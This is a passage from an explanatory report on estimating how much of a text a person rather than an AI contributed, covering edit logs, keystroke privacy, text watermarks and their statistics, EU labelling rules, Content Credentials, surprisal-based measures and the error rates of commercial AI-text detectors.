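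It is difficult to calculate a human share from such a record. Every change the agent makes through Reactant follows a request, so counting who asked would credit people with all of the agent's work, even when a request left much of the decision to the agent. One of three researchers who used Reactant for over four months traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. The student had asked for a change, but probably not that one. The writer's own typing is also the least documented part of the history. Xiao did not formally compare Reactant with other tools, so it is unclear whether the extra detail helps people assign credit more accurately.

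### Two shares from one log

Suppose a student writes a 500-word essay on closing a town's main street to cars. This invented log records eight changes:

| Change | Words kept in the essay | Who initiated it |
|---|---|---|
| Student types an opening that argues for closure | 75 (student) | Student |
| Student asks for three supporting arguments and the AI writes them | 245 (AI) | Student |
| Student deletes one argument as irrelevant to the town | 0 | Student |
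| Student asks for an objection about deliveries and the AI writes it | 100 (AI) | Student |
| AI adds an example from another town, unasked, and the student keeps it | 35 (AI) | AI |
| Student notices a figure without a source and has the AI remove it | 0 | Student |
| AI suggests a better order and the student accepts | 0 | AI |
| Student types a conclusion | 45 (student) | Student |

The 245 words in the second row are those that remained after the later deletions. The student contributed 75 + 45 = 120 of the 500 words, or 24 percent, and initiated 6 of the 8 decisions, or 75 percent.

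Both figures depend on the counting rules. If the student rewrote the paragraph about deliveries but kept its points, 100 words would be credited to the student under HaLLMark's rule, raising the student's share of words to 44 percent. The share of decisions would barely change, from 6 of 8 to 7 of 9. An assessor might also count the AI's choice of three arguments as three more decisions by the AI. The original log would then contain 11 decisions, and the student's share would fall to 55 percent. If accepted suggestions counted as the student's decisions, the student's share of the original eight would be 100 percent.

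Two of the student's decisions left no words in the finished text. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) compares this kind of work to making a poem by blacking out most of a printed page, where the author contributes by removing text. Counting the remaining words does not measure that contribution.

In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, a professor of accounting, calculated both shares for a real essay written with Claude, Anthropic's model, about public letters to the US financial regulator. They saved 26 versions. About 26 percent of the final words came from Zach's edits, 2 percent from an outside editor and 72 percent from Claude. But of 83 substantive changes, Zach attributes 87 percent to people. In one case, Zach noticed that letters quoted as coming from chief executives didn't mention that title. Claude confirmed this and rewrote the example. Without being asked, Claude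 then checked everyone else quoted in the essay and replaced two of them.

Zach argues that who caused each change is a better measure than the word count, and it captures direction and checking that the word count misses. But someone has to decide what counts as a change and who caused it. Zach did this for his own essay, with Claude's help, and an independent coder might have reached a different figure. For a student's essay, a teacher could ask the student about the drafts before classifying the doubtful changes.

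Neither share measures how much difference the person made. In the invented example, the AI might have written an equally good essay from the title alone, or a much worse one. The log doesn't include an essay written that way, so it can't provide the AI-alone baseline.

### What recording costs the writer

Detailed logs let teachers, employers and publishers watch people work. Several writers in Hoque and colleagues' study worried about how readers would react, and one didn't want to share the summary percentage in case people reduced the work to a single number. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* warns that traces designed for auditing may invite undue scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues say that writers should know what the system records, who can see it and how long it is kept, and that institutions need an appeals process.

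Grammarly says that a school can't see an Authorship report unless the student creates it and sends the link. But in *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission?*, St. John's University tells instructors to expect a report with each submission when an assignment uses the tool. A student who needs the grade may have little choice about sharing the report.

Typing can also reveal things unrelated to the essay. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) cites research linking variation in the gaps between keystrokes to the progression of early Parkinson's disease, and another study that classified emotional states from typing with 77 to 88 percent accuracy. Typing rhythm can also identify a person across documents. Condrey argues that typing patterns therefore fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data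 protection law, which strictly limits the use of sensitive data. Article 9 covers biometric data when it is used to uniquely identify a person, so whether it applies may depend on the log's purpose.

Disabled writers face a higher risk of false suspicion. Condrey acknowledges in the paper on typing rhythm that a motor impairment can cause long, irregular pauses that have little to do with planning. Screen readers and braille displays also change the rhythm, and for someone who types with their eyes or a switch, the timing mostly reflects the device. Second-language writers may pause to find words even when copying. Comparing pauses within one session helps with people who simply type slowly, but Condrey says that switch and eye-gaze users would need separate calibration or another form of evidence. Dictation produces no keystrokes. Zach dictated almost all of his instructions and edits,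 so a keystroke log would have missed most of his work.

One response to the privacy problem is to certify the writing process without handing over the log. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Condrey's design, a program on the writer's computer records the typing and summarises its rhythm. About every 30 seconds, it produces a proof that the rhythm falls within the usual human range, that the edits happened in order and that the record belongs to this text. The assessor learns only whether each check passed. The program took 23.4 seconds to generate the proofs for an hour of writing. Each proof was 256 bytes long and took 8.2 milliseconds to check.

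The proofs protect the raw data but are only as reliable as the typing-rhythm test behind them, so a writer whose typing falls outside the usual range would still fail. Condrey evaluated the design with existing typing datasets and simulations but has yet to test it with live writers. The proofs are meant to show that some human wrote the text, not which one, so a university would need a separate way to link them to a student. Because the assessor sees only a pass or a fail, a student who fails unfairly may have to disclose the raw log to appeal.

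## Marking AI output with watermarks and provenance data

If nobody logged the work, the finished text or file may still contain evidence that the AI's provider put there. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the AI's choice of words that someone with the secret key can test for. Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tools made or changed it. Providers designed both to show that an AI was involved, not to measure how much the person contributed.

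### The green-list watermark

The simplest text watermark to follow is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Each time the model is about to write a token, three things happen:

1. A program combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before this one to produce a random-looking number. The same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same number.
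2. The number splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here assumed to be of equal size.
3. The model raises the scores of all the green tokens by a fixed amount and then picks a token in the usual way.

If "grey" and "overcast" would both fit and only "grey" is green, the model becomes more likely to write "grey". If only one word fits, the model will usually write it whether or not it is green. The set of green words changes from one position to the next, so no word becomes noticeably more common and the text reads normally.

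Someone with the key can check a text without the model or the prompt by recreating the split at every position and counting the green tokens. A person writing without the key can't favour green tokens, so about half of theirs will be green by chance. The usual check, a one-proportion z-test described in *BiMark* (2025), measures how many standard deviations the count is from the number expected by chance.

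Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. An unmarked text of this length would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7. So z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of this length would have at least 130 green tokens.

The test needs a reasonably long text. With the same proportion of green tokens, z doubles to 8.49 in an 800-token text and halves to 2.12 in a 50-token one. A checker who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent flags texts with a z above 2.33, so would miss the 50-token text.

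### Why the green count cannot give a share

A z of 4.24 is strong evidence that the model wrote some of the text, but it does not show how much. Each of these texts would have 130 green tokens on average:

| How often the AI picks green | Tokens from the AI | Tokens from the person | Green tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 140 | 60 + 70 = 130 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 80 + 50 = 130 |
| 65% | 200 | 0 | 130 + 0 = 130 |

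The AI's share could be anything from 30 to 100 percent, even before allowing for chance. To narrow the range, the checker would have to know how often the AI picked green tokens in this text. That depends on how much choice it had at each word, which depends on a prompt the checker usually hasn't seen. Many words would fit at most points in a fairy tale, but few would fit in a list of chemical elements. A longer text wouldn't narrow the range. With 20,000 tokens, the checker would know the green rate was very close to 65 percent, but all three explanations would still fit it just as well.

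Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, prove that this problem has no statistical solution. They treat the score at each token as a draw from a mixture:

distribution of scores = (1 − ε) × unmarked distribution + ε × marked distribution

The checker wants to know ε, the marked share. A green-list score is either 1 or 0, so all the scores together give only the proportion of green tokens. With lists of equal size, that proportion is 0.5 × (1 − ε) + μ × ε, where μ is how often the AI picks green. One equation can't determine both ε and μ, so ε is not identifiable, meaning that different values of it would produce exactly the same data. A standard fitting method can still return a single estimate, but when Li and colleagues tried one on simulated data of this kind, its estimates were consistently wrong, even with very large samples.

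### Estimating the share from continuous scores

Some watermarks score each token on a continuous scale, and Li and colleagues prove that these watermarks can reveal the share. Their main example is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The key gives every token in the vocabulary a random-looking number U between 0 and 1. If P is the probability the model assigns to a token, the model writes the token with the highest value of U^(1/P).

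Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" gets 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and "grey" gets 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many positions with the same probabilities but different numbers, it would still write "overcast" 60 percent of the time. The watermark is therefore unbiased, unlike a green list, which shifts the probabilities.

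The checker's score for each token is its number U, here 0.7. A person's choices have nothing to do with these numbers, so their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10 percent of them are below 0.1. The model tends to pick tokens with high numbers and rarely picks one with a very low number. Most of the very low scores in a mixed text therefore come from unmarked tokens, and counting them gives a first estimate of the marked share:

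ε = 1 − (fraction of scores below the cutoff) / (fraction expected in unmarked text)

If 5 percent of the scores are below 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 50 percent.

This estimate is too low, because a few marked tokens also get low scores. If the model were always choosing between two equally likely words, 1 percent of its scores would be below 0.1, and the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.01), or 56 percent. The error is much larger when the text is predictable. If one word had a probability of 90 percent at every step and one alternative had the other 10 percent, about 7 percent of the model's scores would be below 0.1. For a text written entirely by the AI, the uncorrected estimate would then be 30 percent. A lower cutoff reduces this error but leaves fewer scores to count.

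Li and colleagues make the correction using fully marked text from a comparable open model. Their best estimator also uses all the scores instead of only the low ones, and gives more weight to values that better separate marked from unmarked tokens. The best weights depend on the share being estimated, so the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate stabilizes.

They tested the estimators on three open models, which continued passages from 500 documents by 500 tokens each, with the watermark switched on for a known fraction of the tokens. These were the average errors of the best estimator for the Gumbel-max watermark:

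| Text | Temperature | Average error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| News-like | 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Scientific | 1 | 1.1 to 1.7 points |
| News-like | 0.7 | 2.6 to 7.5 points |

The temperature setting controls how readily a model picks less likely words. At 0.7, the model's choices are more predictable and contain less evidence of a watermark. An earlier method that labels each token as marked or unmarked and averages the labels was wrong by 8 to 28 points.

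An examiner with one essay should expect larger errors than these. In a 500-token essay that is half AI-written, only about 25 scores would be below 0.1. That number would typically vary by about 5 by chance, which would move the first estimate by 10 percentage points. The best estimator would do better, but Li and colleagues prove that the error of any method based on these scores can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the text's length. Getting errors down to half a percentage point seems to require pooling scores from many documents. The model also produced the unmarked tokens, so the texts contained no human writing.

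The method can greatly overstate a person's share because it counts scores rather than words. Each score depends on a token and several tokens before it, so changing one word also affects the next few scores. Suppose each score depends on a token and the four before it, and a person replaces a random 5 percent of the tokens in an AI's essay. Only 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the scores would be unaffected. Even a perfect estimator would put the unmarked share of the essay at 23 percent, though the person supplied 5 percent of it.

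The mixture model also assumes that edits are spread fairly evenly through the text. A person who rewrites only the introduction violates that assumption, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may then fail. Even when words were deleted at random, the best estimator's average error was 4 to 7 points, compared with 0.1 for random substitutions.

### Who marks text, and why they have to

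European law has turned text watermarks from an experiment into a common feature of commercial AI. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. It exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

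In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out steps for complying. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signatories also commit to providing ways to detect their marks. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

People and organisations that use AI have a much narrower duty. They must disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so Article 50 doesn't require a student to label an essay or an engineer to label an internal report. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty also lapses if someone has genuinely reviewed the text, documented the review and taken legal responsibility for publishing it. Article 50 doesn't set a maximum AI share, so an editor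 who changes nothing after a careful review can meet these conditions.

Three large providers have deployed text watermarks or begun to:

| Provider | Watermark | Text covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of 19 Claude models worldwide, as of early December 2026 |
| OpenAI | textGrain | API customers who opt in, and eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU under a rollout announced in October 2026 |

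Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to watermark ChatGPT's text, starting in Europe.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and gives each a random-looking value based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidate with the higher value in each pairing advances to the next round. More rounds make the pattern stronger. A checker with the key recalculates the values for the tokens in the text and averages them.

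OpenAI's textGrain combines ideas from the green list and Gumbel-max, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). It uses continuous scores, so estimating a share might be possible in principle, but Li and colleagues tested neither textGrain nor SynthID-Text. The key to Anthropic's watermark can show only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text, according to the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

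### How often the checks work

Editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, its detector finds about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, but only 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words. Finding no mark is therefore weak evidence of human writing. An examiner who thought a passage was equally likely to be a person's own work or watermarked AI text edited this much should still put the chance of AI at 46 percent if the detector finds no mark.

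Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected 39 percent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. Their detector used a simple average, and the providers may have better detectors, so these figures don't show that textGrain is the stronger watermark.

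Detection of watermarked programs was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other. Code often leaves the model little choice in what to write, and most of the programs were short. Between 25 and 31 percent of them were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. This kind of watermark is of little use in programming courses, where an examiner may most want to know whether an agent did the work.

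Outsiders can't measure the error rates of the watermarks that companies use. Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider has disclosed how it calibrated its detector, and that few error rates have been published for text written partly by a person and partly by an AI. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine whether Claude's text was watermarked without having the key. A published test did not find the watermark in any of ten configurations on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern, but the result was formally inconclusive, partly because the model had refused some requests more often than others. An unmarked open model also produced a pattern of similar size.

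Access to the detectors is also limited. Anthropic's is in private preview for eligible organisations, including educational ones, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that OpenAI will give access to researchers first. Each provider has its own key, so a university that wanted to check for text from every major AI would have to use several detectors. If five independent detectors each had a false positive rate of 1 percent, nearly 5 percent of unmarked essays would be flagged by at least one. A student who wanted to challenge a result would depend on the company that produced it, because nobody else can repeat the check.

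Watermarks and provenance data cannot identify text from an AI whose provider does not mark it. People can also run an open model on their own computers and leave the watermark off, as Nemecek and colleagues did to produce their unmarked samples. A student who uses a mainstream chatbot within the rules may therefore be easier to detect than one who sets out to cheat. Detectors that estimate AI involvement from style do not need a mark, but they make errors of their own.

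### Content Credentials

Files can carry a more detailed record than a watermark. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed provenance data, and records that follow it are known as Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard. When a program saves a supported file, it can attach a record containing:

- what the program did, such as creating or editing an image
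- the source files that went into it, which the standard calls ingredients, with any credentials they already had
- a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters the contents
- a digital signature from the program's maker or another issuer.

A checker recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If both checks pass, the file hasn't changed since the issuer signed it, but the record may still have been false or incomplete from the start.

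Content Credentials can distinguish a composite from a work made entirely by AI. Suppose a designer photographs a street and has an AI replace the sky. The record can list the photograph as an ingredient, log the AI edit and label the result as a composite that includes AI-generated material. An assessor would learn that the street came from a camera, which no text watermark could show. But the designer could get the same label if the AI replaced everything except a lamp post, because the label doesn't measure how much of the picture the designer or the AI made.

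The record can also overstate the AI's role. Anthropic attaches a credential when Claude processes a supported file, and warns that the ideas, text or data in a marked file may have come from elsewhere. A person who only had Claude convert a drawing to another format could end up with a file whose credential names Claude.

The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or changing its format, can remove or break the metadata, so it also puts an invisible SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images. If its public checking tool finds neither the metadata nor the watermark, OpenAI draws no firm conclusion about where the image came from. Credentials are least useful for essays and other prose, because copying the words into a new document does not copy the record.

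### Marked words and the person's ideas

A text watermark marks the words the AI chose, which may have little to do with who did the thinking. Suppose a student writes an essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so Anthropic says the translation carries a watermark. The argument and evidence are still the student's, but an examiner who treated the watermarked share of the text as the AI's contribution would give the student almost no credit.

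Proofreading produces a much weaker mark because Claude changes few words, perhaps too few for the mark to be detected. The mark gets stronger as Claude rewrites more. Anthropic acknowledges that detecting a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios points out that press officers who have Claude tidy up their own drafts could therefore find the releases marked as AI output.

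An examiner can also give a student too much credit because an essay has no watermark. A student can ask an AI for a thesis, three arguments and the best objection, then write the essay without copying a sentence. The essay has no watermark because the student chose every word. A process log might reveal the request, but an examiner with only the essay would have to question the student to learn whether they understand the argument.

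## Estimating the human share from the text

Even without a watermark to test for, an assessor can estimate the person's share from the text. This is easiest when the person has kept the prompt, because the assessor can then calculate how much of the output the prompt accounts for. Without the prompt, the assessor must rely on the text's predictability or style, and both can mislead.

### Surprisal and the known prompt

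The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens also show how predictable an existing text is. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. The surprisal of a whole text y, written I(y), is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

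Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate this sum twice. The program first scores the output y without any prompt. It then scores the same words with the person's input x in front of them, which gives I(y given x). If the input already contains most of the content, the output becomes much easier to predict. The human contribution is the fraction of the surprisal that the input removes:

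human contribution = (I(y) − I(y given x)) / I(y)

Suppose a 100-token output has 400 bits of surprisal without the prompt, or 4 bits per token, as if each token were chosen from 16 equally likely ones. With the prompt, the total falls to 100 bits, or 1 bit per token, as if each were chosen from two. The prompt removed 300 of the 400 bits, so the human contribution is 300/400 = 0.75. Xie and colleagues call the 300 bits the mutual information between input and output. In information theory, that term usually means an average over all possible inputs and outputs, but here it describes a single pair.

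To test the measure, the researchers needed texts whose human share was uncontroversially high or low. They took 2,000 each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then produced new versions from progressively less material: the full text with a request to polish it, then a summary, then a title and, except for poems, then a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order for all four kinds of writing.

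Xie and colleagues also asked three annotators to choose which case in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution. The majority choice matched the measure's ranking in 95.93 percent of pairs. But the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements were in pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2. Agreement would probably be lower for closer cases. The annotators also only compared cases with each other, so their answers don't show that a score of 0.75 means a person contributed three-quarters of the work.

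Companies such as OpenAI don't give ordinary chatbot users the probabilities needed for the calculation, so an assessor can use an open model instead. When Xie and colleagues used Llama-3 or Mixtral to score text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models, the order of the scores stayed the same, with polishing highest and subject lowest. The scores varied somewhat depending on which model wrote the text and which scored it, so a university that required a score of at least 0.5 would also have to specify the scoring model.

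They then applied the measure to real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. One user pasted in the opening of a story about a translator and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person. The output nearly repeated the pasted text and scored 0.929. Another user asked for a 50-word description of a fantasy animal, half elephant and half mouse, and that output scored 0.161.

### What the measure credits

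The measure counts everything in the prompt as the person's contribution, whoever wrote it, so the score of 0.929 does not show that the user wrote the story. Even in the test data, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that stood for human input. A student who has one chatbot write an essay and a second one polish it would therefore receive a high score for the second conversation. Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the scores by adding the instructions "Always choose words you rarely use" and "Mimic human writing", which had little effect. But these instructions add no content to the prompt, unlike pasting in somebody else's essay, which adds a great deal.

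The measure also leaves out what people do after the output appears. If a person asks for ten drafts and picks the best, the choice conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is less than 1 percent of a 400-bit text. Even that isn't counted, because the choice is not in the prompt. Yet choosing well can be a person's entire contribution to quality, as with the person who picked a draft worth 75 points when the average was 70. Someone who checks every figure in a report and finds them all correct also gets no credit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing AI output may be significant creative work, and they warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

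Short ideas also score low. The second user thought of the elephant-mouse, without which there would have been nothing to describe, but scored 0.161. Similarly, an engineer might ask an AI to write up a billing fault and mention that it happens only in leap years. If the write-up has 2,000 bits of surprisal and the hint removes 60, the hint's measured contribution is 3 percent, even though it may be the only reason the write-up identifies the right cause. An assessor would have to compare the write-up with what the AI writes without the hint to find out, and that comparison would measure the difference the person made.

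A person's score can change even when their input does not. Xie and colleagues found that scores fell when the model wrote longer outputs from the same title, and when it ran at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random. They regard both results as correct, since a smaller proportion of the output then depends on the input. But a student's contribution to an essay does not shrink when the chatbot's provider raises the temperature.

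### A minimum when the prompt is unknown

An assessor often has only the finished text, which many different prompts could have produced. The person might have typed a title, or typed the entire text and asked the AI to repeat it. Because a contribution close to 1 is always possible, Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have produced the text.

Their method assumes that an AI's output is seldom very surprising once its prompt is known. They had models answer 2,500 real prompts, measured the average surprisal per token of each answer given its prompt, and set a limit one standard deviation above the mean. If a text contains more surprisal than an AI would plausibly add, the method credits the rest to a person:

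minimum contribution = (I(y) − number of tokens × limit) / I(y)

If the limit were 0.8 bits per token, for example, an AI could account for 160 bits of a 200-token text. A 200-token text with 400 bits would need a human contribution of at least (400 − 160) / 400 = 0.6. One with 120 bits would score (120 − 160) / 120 = −0.33. Xie and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that an AI could have produced the text with little or no human contribution.

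These estimates agreed with the annotators on 92.87 percent of the same 1,500 pairs. They also separated human from AI writing well on four public test collections, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99. But the estimates aren't a guaranteed minimum for the person's share. If the average surprisals follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of ordinary AI answers exceed the limit, and the method gives the person too much credit for them.

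A low score can also be misread. A person who writes in plain, predictable sentences may get a minimum of 0.1 for a text they wrote entirely by themselves. The score is technically right, since an AI could have written most of such a text, but an examiner would be wrong to conclude that the text was 10 percent human.

### Detectors that give a degree

Other researchers train a detector to recognise degrees of AI involvement. They have an AI rewrite human writing to varying extents, then calculate a score for each rewrite by comparing it with the original. The detector learns to predict this score from the rewritten text alone, so the meaning of its prediction depends on how the researchers calculated the scores.

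Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, gave ChatGPT randomly selected sentences from real computer science abstracts and asked it to write an abstract based on them. They scored human involvement with BERTScore, which represents each token's meaning in context as a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in the other text. They used the version that measures how much of the person's material reappears in the output, so a single sentence that survives intact in a long abstract could score highly even though the AI wrote everything else.

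Their detector predicts both the overall score and which words came from the person. On new ChatGPT abstracts, its prediction was within 0.15 of the calculated score 98.3 percent of the time. On abstracts by Claude 3, which it had not seen in training, that rate fell to 69.7 percent. Assessors rarely know which model a student used, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

The scores themselves matched human judgement only moderately. Ten people estimated the human share of 55 texts by marking the words they thought a person had contributed. The rank correlation between their estimates and the calculated scores was 0.52. It rose to 0.64 after Guo and colleagues removed the cases that fitted worst, but doing this would raise almost any correlation. So even if the detector predicts the score accurately, the score may not be a good measure of human involvement.

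*EditLens*, from the detection company Pangram Labs and two universities, predicts how much an AI has changed a person's draft. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next, every word has a clear author. If an AI paraphrases the person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the wording is the AI's throughout. Labeling each word as human or AI makes no sense in the second case, so they measure the amount of change instead.

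Pangram's researchers built EditLens to estimate how much AI has changed a text without seeing the original. They gave three language models human texts from before 2022 and instructions drawn from a list of 303, such as fixing mistakes or making the text more descriptive. They then calculated how far the meaning or phrasing of each edited text had moved from the original, and trained EditLens on about 60,000 examples to predict that distance. On their own test set, EditLens distinguished untouched human writing from text with any AI involvement 94.0 percent of the time. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for the commercial detector GPTZero and 73.0 percent for Pangram's product at the time.

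EditLens did somewhat worse on unfamiliar material. Its average F1 score for the three-way sorting fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on business emails, which were absent from its training, and to 0.850 on text from an unfamiliar model. It seems to respond to AI editing in particular rather than to any editing. On a scale from 0 to 1, one round of AI editing raised the score it gave a human text by 0.38 on average, but barely changed the score of an AI text. When human experts edited AI text, the score usually fell.

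A high EditLens score doesn't mean the AI contributed most of the thinking. When Thai and colleagues ran human texts through Grammarly's standard commands, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. Adding detail may well bring in the AI's ideas, but a summary mostly shortens the person's own ideas and gets a similar score because so much of the wording changes.

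Two texts can also have the same score after very different editing. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the score into how much of the text the AI edited and how heavily it edited those parts, then multiplies the two. Rewriting a fifth of an essay almost completely (0.2 × 0.9) and lightly polishing nearly all of it (0.9 × 0.2) both give a score of 0.18. A teacher who allows proofreading would probably object only to the first. The combined scores closely follow EditLens's, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, so the main gain is being able to tell such cases apart.

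A detector trained only to recognise AI-generated text probably can't estimate the human share by measuring how strongly a text resembles AI-generated text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human texts with about 40,000 AI-generated and 273,000 AI-edited ones on 14 features of style. AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its use of words more evenly. AI editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. If a text shows half as much of the generated style, it therefore doesn't follow that AI wrote half of it. The researchers used eight open models, and text from one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, was already much harder to distinguish from human text by these features than text from the other seven.

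Commercial detectors now report degrees of AI use too. The Decoder reports that version 3.0 of Pangram replaced its yes-or-no verdict with four categories: human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) presents a research detector whose four categories are based instead on who created the content and who edited it. It infers the creator from the structure of the argument and the editor from the style of individual phrases. This is closer to what a teacher wants to know, though the structure can't show whether the student got the argument from another chatbot.

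### How often commercial detectors are wrong

Most universities that use a detector buy a commercial one, whose main output is a verdict on whether an AI wrote the text. GPTZero relies partly on perplexity, which is average surprisal expressed as a number of equally likely choices. For example, an average of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2³ = 8. GPTZero also uses burstiness, which is how much surprisal varies through the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Pangram's makers repeatedly retrain it on human texts it wrongly flagged as AI.

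Each detector calculates a score and flags texts above a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags less human text but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the threshold to stay below it. They tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages and AI imitations of them. Only Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, could meet a cap of 0.5 percent without missing much more AI text. The open detector did little better than guessing on most kinds of writing, and on some it did worse. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, so the error rates may be higher on new text.

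Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. It collected passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. It then had three leading models write pieces on similar subjects. Some prompts were only a few words long. Others included five passages by a particular author, whose style the model had to imitate.

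| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

The detectors caught nearly all the AI text from people who made no effort to hide it. They missed much more when the AI imitated a person's writing style, especially in scientific writing, where the three detectors missed between 24 and 29 percent. A student could get this kind of imitation by showing a chatbot five of their old essays. Epoch AI did not test rewriting by hand or with paraphrasing tools, so the miss rate for a determined student may be higher.

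Finding no false positives in 495 passages is a good result, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.6 percent, or higher if passages by the same author tend to get the same verdict. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a larger check, in which Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In the same study, it caught about 71 percent of AI texts in languages other than English, so the lack of a flag is weaker evidence that a person wrote an essay in one of those languages.

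Student-like writing offers a more relevant test than web pages or published fiction. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two detectors on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Applicants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 wrote before ChatGPT was available or within a day of its release, so the researchers treat every flag from those years as false. These are the ranges over the three years, with GPTZero's verdicts counted only when it reported high confidence:

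| Verdicts counted as a flag | GPTZero, per essay | GPTZero, per applicant | Pangram, per essay | Pangram, per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| "AI" or "mixed" | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The rates per applicant are higher because each person submitted at least five essays, and one flagged essay was enough to count the applicant. The difference between the rows matters more for measuring human contribution. A "mixed" verdict suggests that a person and an AI both worked on the text, and including these verdicts increased false positives several-fold. With them included, Pangram would have flagged nearly one in eight applicants in 2022. The detectors were therefore much more reliable at identifying essays written mostly by AI than partial use.

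Experienced readers are no substitute for detection software. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 later essays on how likely AI was to have written them. Their ratings predicted GPTZero's verdicts with an AUC of 0.70, which is better than chance but far too weak to justify an accusation.

### Errors on non-native writers

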